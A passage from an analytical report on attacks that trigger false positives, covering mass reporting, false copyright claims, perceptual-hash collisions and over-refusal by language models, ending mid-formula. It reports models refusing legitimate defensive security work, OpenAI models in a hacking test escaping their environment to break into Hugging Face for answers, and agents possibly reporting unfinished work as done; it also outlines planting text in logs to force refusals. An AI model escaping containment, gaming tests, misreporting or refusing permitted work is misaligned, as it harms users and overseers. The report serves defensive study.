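If staff receive 200 alarms, 40 of them actionable, and have time to answer 150, they miss or delay 10 of the 40. If an attacker adds 200 false alarms, they miss or delay 25, even though the monitors still detect every emergency.

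Fatigue makes this worse by reducing $c$, and its effects can outlast the attack. If staff widen an alarm's limits to an unsafe range or switch the sound off, the monitor stays quiet during real emergencies until somebody restores the settings.

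## False reports and forged matches in content moderation

Social networks and video sites let users report content, so anyone with an account can file a false report. Planting a false finding in a hospital is harder because the attacker needs access to a scanner, a network or a model's prompt. People who file false reports usually want to silence someone by getting the platform to remove a post or an account.

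### Mass reporting

In a mass-reporting attack, a group of people agree to report the same target. Meta's *Quarterly Adversarial Threat Report* (2022) describes a network in Indonesia with about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages. Its members falsely reported people, mostly in the country's Wahhabi Muslim community, for hate speech, terrorism and bullying. To avoid detection, they replaced letters with numbers when they posted about a target. Some created fake accounts in a real person's name, then reported the real person as the impostor.

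Meta has removed similar networks elsewhere. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes one in Vietnam that sent hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against critics of the government, mainly from real and duplicate accounts. *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* (Nimmo and Agranovich, 2022) describes one in Russia that falsely reported people in Ukraine and Russia for violations. According to Euronews (2022), the Russian network had about 200 accounts and coordinated mainly in a Facebook group that was supposedly about cooking. These sources describe the networks' aims, but not how many of their targets lost posts or accounts.

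Platforms don't publish exactly how the number of reports affects their decisions. A burst of reports may trigger an automatic restriction. In Global Voices' *Similar type of bot attacks target Instagram profiles of Serbian student movement* (2025), a student describes mass reports designed to make Meta's AI lock a profile until somebody reviews it. A system that does this fails closed, so the attack succeeds at least until the review.

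A large number of reports could also work by causing repeated reviews. Suppose each review of a harmless account has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation. If 50 reports lead to 50 independent reviews, the chance of at least one wrong finding is

$$1-(1-0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64.$$

A platform can reduce this risk by grouping reports about the same post, but an attacker can respond by reporting many posts or citing different rules.

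MFRR's *Serbia* (2026), a statement by a coalition of press-freedom groups, describes at least 12 attacks on the Instagram accounts of Serbian media outlets and photojournalists in January 2026. Two photojournalists lost their accounts after dozens of fake profiles reported them. Instead of reporting an account, other attackers sent it thousands of fake followers, and Meta's systems suspended it for unusual activity under a rule against faking popularity.

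Meta restored all the accounts after the victims contacted its support team directly. When the news site Radar had no account, somebody created a fake one in its name. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which mainly covers the first half of 2026, has no section on mass reporting and so gives no official explanation of the attacks.

Victims often can't prove that reports caused a removal, because they don't see who reported them. TikTok creators in Ethiopia blamed mass reporting for sudden suspensions, some of which coincided with rivalries. In Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Ethiopia media report alleges that the weaponization of content moderation is silencing*, TikTok replies that it reviews reported videos and that the evidence for "mass-reporting services" consists of a few anecdotes. The timing of the suspensions is suspicious, but a popular creator in a public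 quarrel may also attract sincere complaints.

### Claiming somebody else's work

A copyright claim can remove a video with a single complaint. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the process on YouTube goes roughly as follows:

1. The claimant fills in a web form, stating that they own a work and that the video copies it.
2. If the request looks valid, YouTube removes the video and gives the uploader a strike. Three strikes can cost them the channel.
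3. The uploader can send a counter notification that explains their right to use the material and includes their address.
4. If YouTube accepts the counter notification, it sends a copy to the claimant, who has 10 business days to show that they have gone to court.
5. If the claimant doesn't, YouTube restores the video.

The law makes removal the safe choice. A platform that promptly removes material after a valid notice is protected from damages for the user's infringement, and from liability to the uploader if it follows the counter-notice procedure. If it ignores a valid notice, it can lose its protection, and US courts can award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement. YouTube also says that it isn't a court and can't determine who owns a work.

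Most copyright claims on YouTube come from Content ID. A rights holder supplies a reference file, YouTube compares uploads with it, and a match automatically produces a claim without a notice for each video. The rights holder can then block the video or take its advertising revenue. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, which summarises YouTube's latest copyright transparency report, 4,454 rights holders used the system that year and chose the revenue for over 90% of claims. A false Content ID claim is therefore more likely to take the uploader's revenue than to block the video.

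Anyone can use the web form, and abuse is much more common there. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the form's removal requests in 2025 to be likely false assertions of ownership, over ten times the rate for its other copyright tools. YouTube's report on the second half of 2023 lists typical abusers, including competitors, people who want to remove criticism of themselves, and "backdaters", who copy a work and pretend to have made it first.

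Musician Samantha Shokin's case shows how hard an appeal can be. *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell* (Gault, 2026) reports that YouTube removed her recording of a public-domain Bulgarian folk song after a claim by Media Nov Records, which runs 500 channels of AI-generated material. YouTube refused both of her counter notifications, saying it was unclear whether she had a valid reason, and told her to contact the claimant, who didn't answer. The day after Gault's article, *AI Music Company Running 500 YouTube Channels Gets a Real Musician's Original* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the company had withdrawn its claim.

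The claim could have begun as a mistake, although Gault presents the case as abuse. A sample company had sold Shokin's voice without her knowledge, and dozens of other songs contained it. Software searching for copies of one of those songs could have found the original.

Restricting access to Content ID doesn't keep out everyone with a false claim. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) describes how a user filed claims against another singer's videos through a music distributor that had access. A bad reference file can do far more damage than a bad notice. YouTube describes a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover and ended up making claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's own. That was an accident, but someone could do the same deliberately.

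### Copyright as a political weapon

Attackers also file copyright claims on work they have no wish to own. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) describes people who threatened to take down posts about Bangladesh's 2024 uprising. Waves of claims reportedly followed, and some of those people later boasted publicly with screenshots of the removals, which makes this one of the clearer cases of intent.

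The evidence from Albania is more mixed. In August 2026 the campaign group Repro Uncensored said it had confirmed dozens of removals and restrictions of accounts that documented protests against a luxury development on a protected coast. The group's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution* attributes most of them to coordinated copyright reports, and quotes its founder as saying that one person admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. According to the European Federation of Journalists, Meta acknowledged that it had removed some accounts by mistake and had restored them. But SafeJournalists' *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* notes that Meta did not say what caused the errors or whether abusive reports contributed. The evidence of a paid campaign comes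 mainly from Repro Uncensored.

Some police officers have tried to trigger automatic copyright matching by playing music while being filmed, without filing any claim. In 2021, a sheriff's officer in Oakland, California, played a Taylor Swift song on his phone while activists filmed him, and told them this would keep the video off YouTube. In 2022, police in Santa Ana played Disney songs loudly during an investigation that a local man was filming, and an officer said copyright was the reason.

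In this trick the reference file is genuine and the match is correct, because the song is in the recording. The uploader must either argue that the use is lawful, for instance because the music is incidental to footage of public interest, or edit out the sound and perhaps lose what the officer said. The trick doesn't always work, because the rights holder may take only the advertising revenue and leave the video up. The Oakland video stayed on YouTube and drew far more attention because of the song.

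### Giving a harmless picture a banned fingerprint

Platforms also check pictures against lists of banned ones, especially known images of child sexual abuse. They compare perceptual hashes, which are short fingerprints that change little when a picture is slightly edited. An ordinary cryptographic hash, a code calculated from a file, would miss edited copies because changing one pixel changes the whole code. A simple perceptual hash called aHash shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares and records a 1 for every square brighter than the average and a 0 for the rest. Two pictures match if their 64-bit fingerprints differ in no more than a set number of bits.

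Because the fingerprint discards most of the detail, many different pictures share it. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) describes an attack that alters a harmless picture, too slightly for people to notice, so that its fingerprint matches that of a harmful one. The same method can give a harmful picture the fingerprint of a harmless one. In general terms, the attacker starts with a harmless picture $x$ and a banned fingerprint $t$, and looks for a small change $\delta$ that minimises

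$$d\big(h(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\|\delta\|,$$

where $h$ is the hash, $d$ counts the bits that differ and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search avoids visible changes. Since bits jump between 0 and 1, the search works with the continuous numbers from which the hash calculates them.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, showed that an attacker who knows the hashing algorithm can forge matches very reliably. With tiny changes, they produced exact matches for nearly every pair of images and type of hash they tried, including hashes that don't use machine learning. Some of their forgeries also worked on hashes of other sizes or designs, so keeping an algorithm secret may not be enough to prevent these attacks.

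In August 2021, Apple announced that it would check users' photos with a hash called NeuralHash before they were uploaded to iCloud. Researchers soon extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software. *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021) showed that minor visual changes could make unrelated images match. Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NeuralHash*, then produced near-matches without access to the model's parameters. They used the fact that NeuralHash is approximately linear, so its output responds fairly predictably to changes in a picture. Apple's system required an exact match, so a near-match would not have triggered it, but one could trigger a system that tolerates a few different bits.

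Apple planned to do nothing until an account had about 30 matches. It would then apply a second, secret hash to smaller copies of the matching pictures, and a person would look at any that still matched before Apple reported the user. The threshold protects well against accidental matches but poorly against an attacker, who can send 30 forged pictures as easily as one. The second hash is a better defence if it differs enough from the first that the same forgery won't fool both. Human reviewers should recognise a forged picture of a cat immediately, but could find it harder to tell from a small, blurred copy that a pornographic picture shows adults and is lawful.

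Bhatia and Meng propose a fix based on standard cryptography. If the fix only scrambles the finished hash, it would hide near-matches from an attacker, but two pictures with identical hashes would still match.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer warn that an attacker could poison the list of banned fingerprints without sending the victim anything. For example, an attacker could alter a picture that breaks the rules until it has the same fingerprint as a popular harmless one, then report it. A moderator would be right to ban the altered picture. But if the platform adds its fingerprint to the list without checking for innocent matches, the platform will start blocking the harmless picture too. As with the poisoned spam filter, the system learns to block harmless material from a correct label.

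### What a false match could cost

Apple abandoned its plan in 2022, so nobody lost an account because of a forged NeuralHash match. A case at Google shows what could happen to a victim. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his toddler's infected groin for a doctor. Google disabled his account and reported him. According to *The New York Times*, he lost his email, photographs and phone number, and Google refused to restore the account even after the police investigated and cleared him.

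A classifier, not a hash match, flagged those photographs, and no attacker was involved. A false hash match could be even harder to contest because it appears to identify a specific banned image. The accused can't inspect that image, since possessing it is a crime and the lists are secret, so they would depend on a reviewer or investigator to compare the pictures. Even a quick acquittal might not undo the harm to their family life or job if others had heard about the accusation.

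### Why platforms prefer to remove

Some laws outside copyright also punish platforms more for missing harmful content than for removing lawful content. US law requires companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material they discover, and fines those that knowingly fail to. The Take It Down Act gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images published without consent, and protects them if they remove a lawful image in good faith.

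Public blame adds to the pressure. A video of an attack that stays online can cause a scandal, whereas often only the affected user and their followers notice a wrongful removal. MFRR cites European law that requires platforms to tell users about a restriction without undue delay and give specific reasons for it. This helps a victim appeal, but the account may already be offline.

Platforms have a serious argument for acting quickly, because a delay can leave someone exposed to threats or let an abuse image spread. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, upheld a permanent ban on an account that had posted severe threats of violence against a journalist. But the Board also raised concerns about due process in how Meta disables accounts.

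The platforms also cite volume in their defence. YouTube handled about 2.5 billion Content ID claims in 2025, or 79 every second. If a person spent one minute on each, YouTube would need about 21,000 full-time reviewers. TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”* reports that Google Search processed more than five billion removal requests in the same year, many for pages that weren't in its index.

For reports about its other rules, YouTube says that human reviewers check flagged videos and creators can appeal most removals. But false reports also take up reviewers' time. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that it had to process 838 unusable AI-generated copyright notices from one firm in the second half of 2025. It suspects that such firms earn money for each report, valid or not.

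### How often appeals succeed

Uploaders disputed 12.8 million Content ID claims in 2025, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67% of those disputes. Of those who lost and appealed, 75% won. The claimant decides whether to give up the claim, so these percentages don't measure YouTube's error rate. A dispute also succeeds if the claimant doesn't reply within 30 days, so some valid claims probably lapse.

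About 8.7 million disputes succeeded, but the total number of errors could be much higher. Nobody knows how many of the 2.49 billion undisputed claims were wrong. If 1% were, that would add about 25 million errors.

Uploaders may not dispute a false claim because the lost advertising revenue is too small to matter or because they do not know their rights. A counter notification also requires an address, which an activist may not want to give to a hostile claimant. In the second half of 2023, uploaders did not appeal 94% of the disputes they lost, although 54% of appeals succeeded.

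YouTube rejects many counter notifications before the claimant sees them. It forwarded only 21% of those about removals in the second half of 2023. Some of the rejected ones had obvious faults, such as arguing that crediting the owner was enough. But a rejection doesn't prove that the removal was right, as Shokin's two failed attempts show.

The 6% rate of abusive requests is similarly incomplete, because it counts only the lies that YouTube's reviewers recognised. If a false claimant fools them, the request counts as an ordinary removal. Even a successful appeal can come too late. If an attacker gets a video of a protest removed and YouTube restores it two weeks later, the protest may already be over.

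## Why these errors pass unnoticed and what they cost

When a language model refuses a harmless request, or a scanner ends without a verdict, the victim may not realise anything has gone wrong, and the operator is even less likely to find out. By contrast, an uploader whose video disappears from YouTube knows what is missing and can dispute the claim against it.

### Nobody sees the missing answer

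If a safeguard lets a harmful request through, the harm may surface later as a break-in, a complaint or a news story, and somebody can trace it back. A wrongful block leaves no such evidence, because nobody sees the answer the model would have given. The operator also rarely learns which blocked requests were harmless, since someone would have to read and judge each one.

Suppose a classifier blocks 159 of 10,000 requests, and 99 of the 159 are harmless. Until somebody labels the blocked requests, the log looks the same as it would if only 9 were harmless. Similarly, the security executive Phil Venables says people can't tell a broken security control from a working one until they test it, in a proposal summarised in tl;dr sec's *Hugging Face's Incident Report, Context Bombs, AI does Cryptanalysis*.

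Sometimes even the user can't tell that a request was blocked. Anthropic's Fable 5 at first didn't tell users when it downgraded some requests it had flagged as frontier AI development. After criticism, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that users would now see each switch to the older Opus 4.8, and that software calling the model would receive a reason for each refusal.

### Attacks that look like caution

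A refusal can mislead even when the user sees it. In April 2026, Graham Helton asked Claude Code about new configuration options for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer uses the version-control program git. The reply was an error message saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy (Helton, 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). The message named a category, "violative cyber content", but not the words that had triggered it.

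Helton's case involved no attacker, but a victim of planted text could easily get the same message and would have good reason to blame an overcautious model. If a company's staff get 1,000 accidental refusals a year and 10 caused by attacks, someone who always blames the model is right 99% of the time. The logged policy violations in the Wikipedia incident also seemed at first to be the agent's fault, not an attacker's.

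Frequent accidental refusals also hide those caused by an attack. If a model wrongly refuses 12% of a security team's requests, the number in a batch of 100 will usually fall between 6 and 18. Five extra refusals would not stand out unless accidental refusals were much rarer, as they seem to be on medical questions. Reducing accidental refusals should therefore make attacks easier to detect, even if it does nothing to prevent them.

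### Blocks that count as successes

A dashboard that reports "threats blocked" counts every block as a success. In the example above, if an attacker gets 500 more harmless requests blocked, the total rises from 159 to 659, and a manager may conclude that the safeguard is working well. It is unclear how many operators make this mistake.

A theft from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, shows how routine errors can hide an attack. Hackers used stolen API keys, the codes that give software access to a model, and nobody noticed for weeks. According to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*, METR was used to odd rate limits and errors because it runs large tests, and its dashboard did not show rate-limited requests to all users. Rate limits restrict how many requests a customer can make and are unrelated to safety, but staff who expect refusals and have no chart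 of them could miss a refusal caused by an attacker in the same way.

An analyst who lets an attack through may have to explain it to a manager, but few people ever trace a wrongful block to the person who approved it. An analyst in doubt therefore has a personal reason to block, much as copyright law gives platforms a reason to remove videos. This argument rests on incentives, and some employers have the opposite incentive. A shop will hear from its own sales staff if its fraud filter loses sales by rejecting customers.

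### Users who work around the block

Complaints could reveal errors that the logs don't, but complaining usually takes longer than trying again. The error message Helton received suggested editing the last message or starting a new session. If either works, the provider's records show a refused request followed by an ordinary one.

Other users switch to a different provider. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) described fears that restrictions on US models would drive security customers to Chinese rivals. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model but also told the providers about the refusals, which a smaller customer might not bother to do.

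Automated agents may be unable to work around a refusal. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can't rephrase a refused request as a person can, so an agent cleaning up after an intrusion might leave the system exposed and still report that it had finished. This applies only to agents without a fallback, because a developer can program an agent to retry or to call another model. The paper did not test any agents, so how often one would wrongly report success remains an open question.

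### What defenders lose

Campbell and colleagues analysed 2,390 prompts that students sent to language models during the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition in the United States, along with the replies. In the competition, student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Because the exercise was authorised, the researchers treated every refusal as a mistake.

A program searched the replies for typical wording, such as statements of inability, references to policy and warnings about misuse. It counted 291 refusals.

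| Prompts | Share refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
| Sent to GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Sent to Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With a word such as "exploit", "payload" or "shell" | 30.5% |
| Without such a word | 11.2% |
| Stating that the user is authorised | 21.8% |
| Without such a statement | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making settings more secure) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
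| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Each prompt seems to have gone to only one model, since 291 is 12.2% of 2,390. Some of the difference between the models may therefore come from differences between the prompts.

The models refused prompts with security-sensitive words 2.72 times as often as other prompts. The published percentages are consistent with 36 refusals among 118 prompts with such words and 255 among 2,272 without them. The comparison group appears to be every other prompt in the dataset, although Campbell and colleagues call the two groups "semantically equivalent". Prompts with these words may also have asked for more sensitive things, so the words may explain only part of the difference. They can't explain most of the refusals, because about seven in eight refused prompts contained none of them.

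The researchers therefore looked at the meaning of the whole prompt. A classifier that used each prompt's embedding ranked a refused prompt above an answered one 83% of the time. One that used only the listed words and the statements of authorisation did so 57% of the time, little better than guessing. Campbell and colleagues conclude that models react to how close a prompt is in meaning to harmful requests. This is plausible, although the listed words would have predicted poorly in any case because so few prompts contained them.

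Most surprisingly, students who said they were authorised, by writing that they were "on the blue team" (the defenders) or taking part in a sanctioned competition, got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to distrust such statements because people who attempt jailbreaks often make them. When the researchers reworded refused prompts to remove the statements, the refusal rate for this group fell from 21.8% to 13.7%.

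The numbers behind this are small. The percentages imply about 135 prompts with a statement of authorisation, so the fall amounts to roughly 11 refusals. Models also vary between attempts, and some would probably have answered the original wording on a second try. Resending the refused prompts unchanged would have shown how many. The highest rate in the study, 50% for prompts with both a sensitive word and a statement of authorisation, seems to come from only ten prompts. The results still give reason to doubt that a defender can get past a refusal just by explaining who they are.

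The counting method is a bigger problem for the figures on individual tasks. The program counted a reply as a refusal if it contained any of certain phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware might well contain. Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found refusals in 35%, compared with the program's 50%. Campbell and colleagues therefore treat their rates as upper bounds.

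That doesn't follow for the overall rate, because the program missed some refusals too. The published agreement between people and program implies that 35% of the flagged replies were not refusals and that 5% of the unflagged ones were. A sample in which half the replies were flagged also can't be a simple random sample of data in which 12% were. If the researchers deliberately chose equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies, the corrected overall rate is

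$$0.122 \times 0.65 + 0.878 \times 0.05 \approx 0.123,$$

almost exactly the published one. The overall figure may therefore be about right, while the figures for malware analysis and system hardening could be well above the true rates.

All three models date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. But models have continued to refuse defensive work, and in July 2026 these refusals affected a real investigation.

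### The Hugging Face intrusion

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. Hugging Face did not yet know who was responsible when it published its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. Its staff wanted to use language models to work out what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events.

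They started with leading commercial models. Analysing the log meant submitting large amounts of real attack commands and code for exploiting vulnerabilities, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face's second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), said that the models had "refused a large part of that work".

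The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own computers. It used the model to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

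It is hard to establish how much harm the refusals did. Hugging Face doesn't say in its first account how much time it lost, or that the refusals let the intruder do more damage. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says the switch delayed the response but gives no figure. Bianco argues more persuasively that Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because its business is hosting open-weight models. Most companies would have had to continue by hand.

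When an intruder may have stolen credentials, a refusal that delays finding out which keys are at risk gives the thief more time to use them. In October 2026, OpenCode, which makes an AI coding tool, said that a breach of its Console service may have exposed AI provider keys belonging to 1.4% of users. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) reports that this led to notices about revoking the keys. A stolen key works until somebody revokes it, and METR's $600,000 bill shows how much a thief can spend in a few weeks.

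At Hugging Face, ordinary attack commands were enough to stop the analysis. An intruder could make this more likely by putting text meant to trigger a refusal into file names and commands, which would reach the investigators' model through the log.

### When false refusals are worth it

Hugging Face itself says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures" on hosted models. For the gravest kinds of misuse, a large number of false refusals can be a reasonable price for preventing one disaster. Let $H$ be the harm that a dangerous request would cause if the model helped, $q$ the chance that refusing it really prevents the harm, and $c$ the average cost of a false refusal. For each dangerous request that it stops, a safeguard is worth having if it causes fewer than

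$$N = \frac{qH}{c}$$

false refusals.

If a biological attack would cause \$1 billion of damage and each false refusal wastes \$10 of somebody's time, up to 100 million false refusals would be acceptable to prevent the attack, assuming refusing always prevented it. Even if 99 out of 100 attackers found the same help elsewhere, up to a million would still be acceptable. For a hacking attack that would cause \$100,000 of damage, with the same 1% chance of prevention, the limit is only 100.

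The argument is therefore strongest where the harm is enormous and the help is hard to find elsewhere, and weaker for much ordinary hacking. Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026), a blog post about research by the security group Unit 42, describes an attacker who first tried Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Refusals limited both tools to peripheral tasks but didn't stop the operation, because the attacker gave the main work to an agent running on a DeepSeek model, which found and attacked targets without further instructions.

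Deliberate attacks also undermine the assumption that a false refusal costs about \$10. That may be a fair average for accidental refusals, which mostly affect people who can reword a question or wait. An attacker can choose the victim and the moment, for instance by stopping a malware scan just as an infected file arrives. The false refusal then costs as much as the infection. An attacker can also cause more false refusals at little expense, so a ratio that was acceptable when the developer measured it may not stay acceptable.

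Another reply is that defenders can get special access. Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program whose Defense Access tier covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of work its models refused to do for Hugging Face. Applicants have to identify themselves, describe their security work and attest that they have certain security controls, so a company should apply before it has an emergency. This could solve much of the problem for security teams whose own requests sound dangerous, but it doesn't help an ordinary user whose question about tea leads the model to a planted warning.

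Special access for security work may also fail against an attacker who picks a different subject. According to tl;dr sec, the content that worked on the Western models in Tracebit's decoy experiment was biological. Anthropic adjusts its safeguards for approved users but says its usage policy "still applies in full", so approval for security work probably won't stop planted text about biology from triggering a refusal. Daybreak Blue, which failed on the fingerprinting script with the poison-themed names, is one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models, according to ThreatCluster's *Daybreak Red* (2026).

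## How to evaluate a system when its two errors cost different amounts

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a long document of test results. Cards from 2026 report false refusals, but mostly for harmless requests that nobody has tampered with.

### What system cards and benchmarks measure now

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model with two sets of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and blocks more requests about biology and cybersecurity than Mythos, which is for approved customers. To measure over-refusal, Anthropic asked the model harmless questions about sensitive subjects in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model refused none of them through the API and 0.34% with the instructions it gets in the claude.ai app.

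Those tests left out the classifiers and other safeguards normally used with the model. Anthropic tested the cybersecurity classifiers separately, on sessions that a language model had identified as purely defensive in a sample of earlier traffic. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer of these sessions than Fable 5 but more than Claude Opus 5. None of these tests included an attacker trying to cause refusals.

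In the card's prompt-injection tests, attackers try to make an agent do something harmful. On one benchmark, for example, they try to make it leak private data, destroy files or send money. Planted text that only made the agent refuse would not count as a successful attack.

The same tests give one hint about false positives. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older model, Opus 4.8, usually handles it instead. This switch happened in 23% of runs on the benchmark, and for 95% and about 64% of requests in two coding tests with an automated attacker. Anthropic's discussion of these tests doesn't give the rate for the same tasks without planted text, so it isn't clear how much of the switching the attacker caused. Some of the planted text may also have been dangerous enough to justify a block.

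OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar test of over-refusal, which uses legitimate requests that are sensitive or easy to misread. OpenAI plots the results against how safely each model handles harmful requests, and Astra does better than its predecessors on both measures. In the card's jailbreak tests, the attacker wants harmful help, and in an outside test of prompt injection, the attacker wants harmful actions such as data theft. These percentages don't describe the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out in November, and Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reviews the card for Fable 5.2, another newer model.

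Public benchmarks differ in which error they count. According to Campbell and colleagues, HarmBench scores every refusal as a good result, OR-Bench measures only over-refusal, and FORTRESS measures both over-refusal and successful jailbreaks. CyberSecEval 2 reports a false refusal rate on synthetic hacking exercises. Campbell and colleagues don't describe any of the four as testing whether an attacker can cause refusals. Zhang and colleagues call this missing measurement "adversarial robustness to false positives". Researchers who develop such attacks measure it, but each team chooses its own targets and rules, so their success rates are hard to compare.

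### When blocking is cheaper

To decide how many false positives are acceptable, an operator has to compare the costs of the two errors. Let $p$ be the probability that a request is harmful, $C_{FP}$ the cost of blocking a harmless request and $C_{FN}$ the cost of letting a harmful one through. If correct decisions cost nothing, blocking has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and passing has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Blocking is cheaper when

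$$p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}.$$

If a miss and a wrongful block are equally bad, the system should block requests that are more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1/101, or about 1%, and the system should block even a request that is 98% likely to be harmless.

The same reasoning works with a third option, such as sending the request to a reviewer. Suppose a wrongful block costs 1, a miss costs 100 and a review costs 0.5. The lowest expected cost comes from passing requests with less than a 0.5% chance of being harmful, reviewing those between 0.5% and 50%, and blocking the rest. This assumes that reviewers are always right and always have enough time.

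The formula needs a real probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, and it gives a new request a score of 0.9. In the training data, this means odds of 9 to 1 that the request is harmful. If only 1 request in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, the odds are 9 to 999, which is a probability of about 0.9%. With the 100-to-1 costs above, this is slightly below the threshold for blocking, so the system should let the request through.

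### Rare harm and frequent alarms

An intrusion detector that rarely flags harmless activity can still raise mostly false alarms if the base rate, the share of all cases that are harmful, is low. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Stefan Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a computer system that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. A detector that catches all 20 and wrongly flags only 1 in 100,000 harmless records still raises about 10 false alarms a day, so a third of its alarms are false. If it flags 1 in 1,000 harmless records, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are real.

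Whether 2% is acceptable depends on how much work each alarm creates. A security analyst who has to investigate every alarm will soon stop taking them seriously. If an alarm only makes a program repeat an automatic check, the same detector could be well worth having.

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed a way to include these costs in *Decision Curve Analysis* (2006), which is about medical prediction models. They calculate a model's net benefit:

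$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{t}{1-t}$$

For a filter, $TP$ is the number of harmful requests it blocks, $FP$ is the number of harmless ones it blocks, $n$ is the total number of requests and $t$ is the threshold probability. The last fraction equals $C_{FP}/C_{FN}$ when the threshold follows the cost rule. A doctor whose threshold for ordering a biopsy is a 10% risk of cancer implicitly treats one missed cancer as nine times as bad as one needless biopsy, so each needless biopsy offsets a ninth of the benefit of finding a cancer.

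Blocking nothing has a net benefit of zero, so a filter with a negative net benefit is worse than no filter. Vickers and Elkin plot net benefit over a range of thresholds, which is useful when people disagree about how much worse one error is than the other. If one filter is better at every plausible threshold, they can choose it without settling the disagreement.

### How an attack hides in the average

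All of these calculations can go wrong if the operator uses error rates from ordinary traffic and an attacker then changes the traffic. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 950 of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. An attacker then tampers with a prompt template that 2% of the harmless users share, and the filter blocks 97% of their requests, the rate that Zhang and colleagues achieved against Llama Guard 3. If those users send 2% of the harmless requests, the number of wrongful blocks is

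$$0.97 \times 19{,}980 + 0.005 \times 979{,}020 \approx 24{,}276.$$

| | Ordinary traffic | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught, of 1,000 | 950 | 950 |
| Harmless requests blocked, of 999,000 | 4,995 | 24,276 |
| Average false-positive rate | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| False-positive rate for the affected users | 0.5% | 97% |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 16% | 3.8% |
| Total cost, if a block costs 1 and a miss 100 | 9,995 | 29,276 |
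| Net benefit per million requests | 900 | 707 |

The total cost almost triples, but an operator who watches only the catch rate sees no change. The average false-positive rate also stays low enough to look like an ordinary fault. If the attacker reached only 0.1% of harmless users, the average would rise from 0.5% to about 0.6%, although those users would be almost completely locked out. The net benefit remains positive, which means the filter is still better than none, but it doesn't show whether the operator should accept the attack.

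The cost rule is still right, but the filter's estimate of $p$ is now wrong for the affected users, because a high score no longer means that their requests are probably harmful.

### A worst-case false-positive rate

A test for this kind of attack should report the worst-case false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases blocked when an attacker of stated powers is trying to get them blocked. If $H$ is a set of harmless cases, $f$ is the system and $A$ is the set of changes that the attacker can make, the rate is

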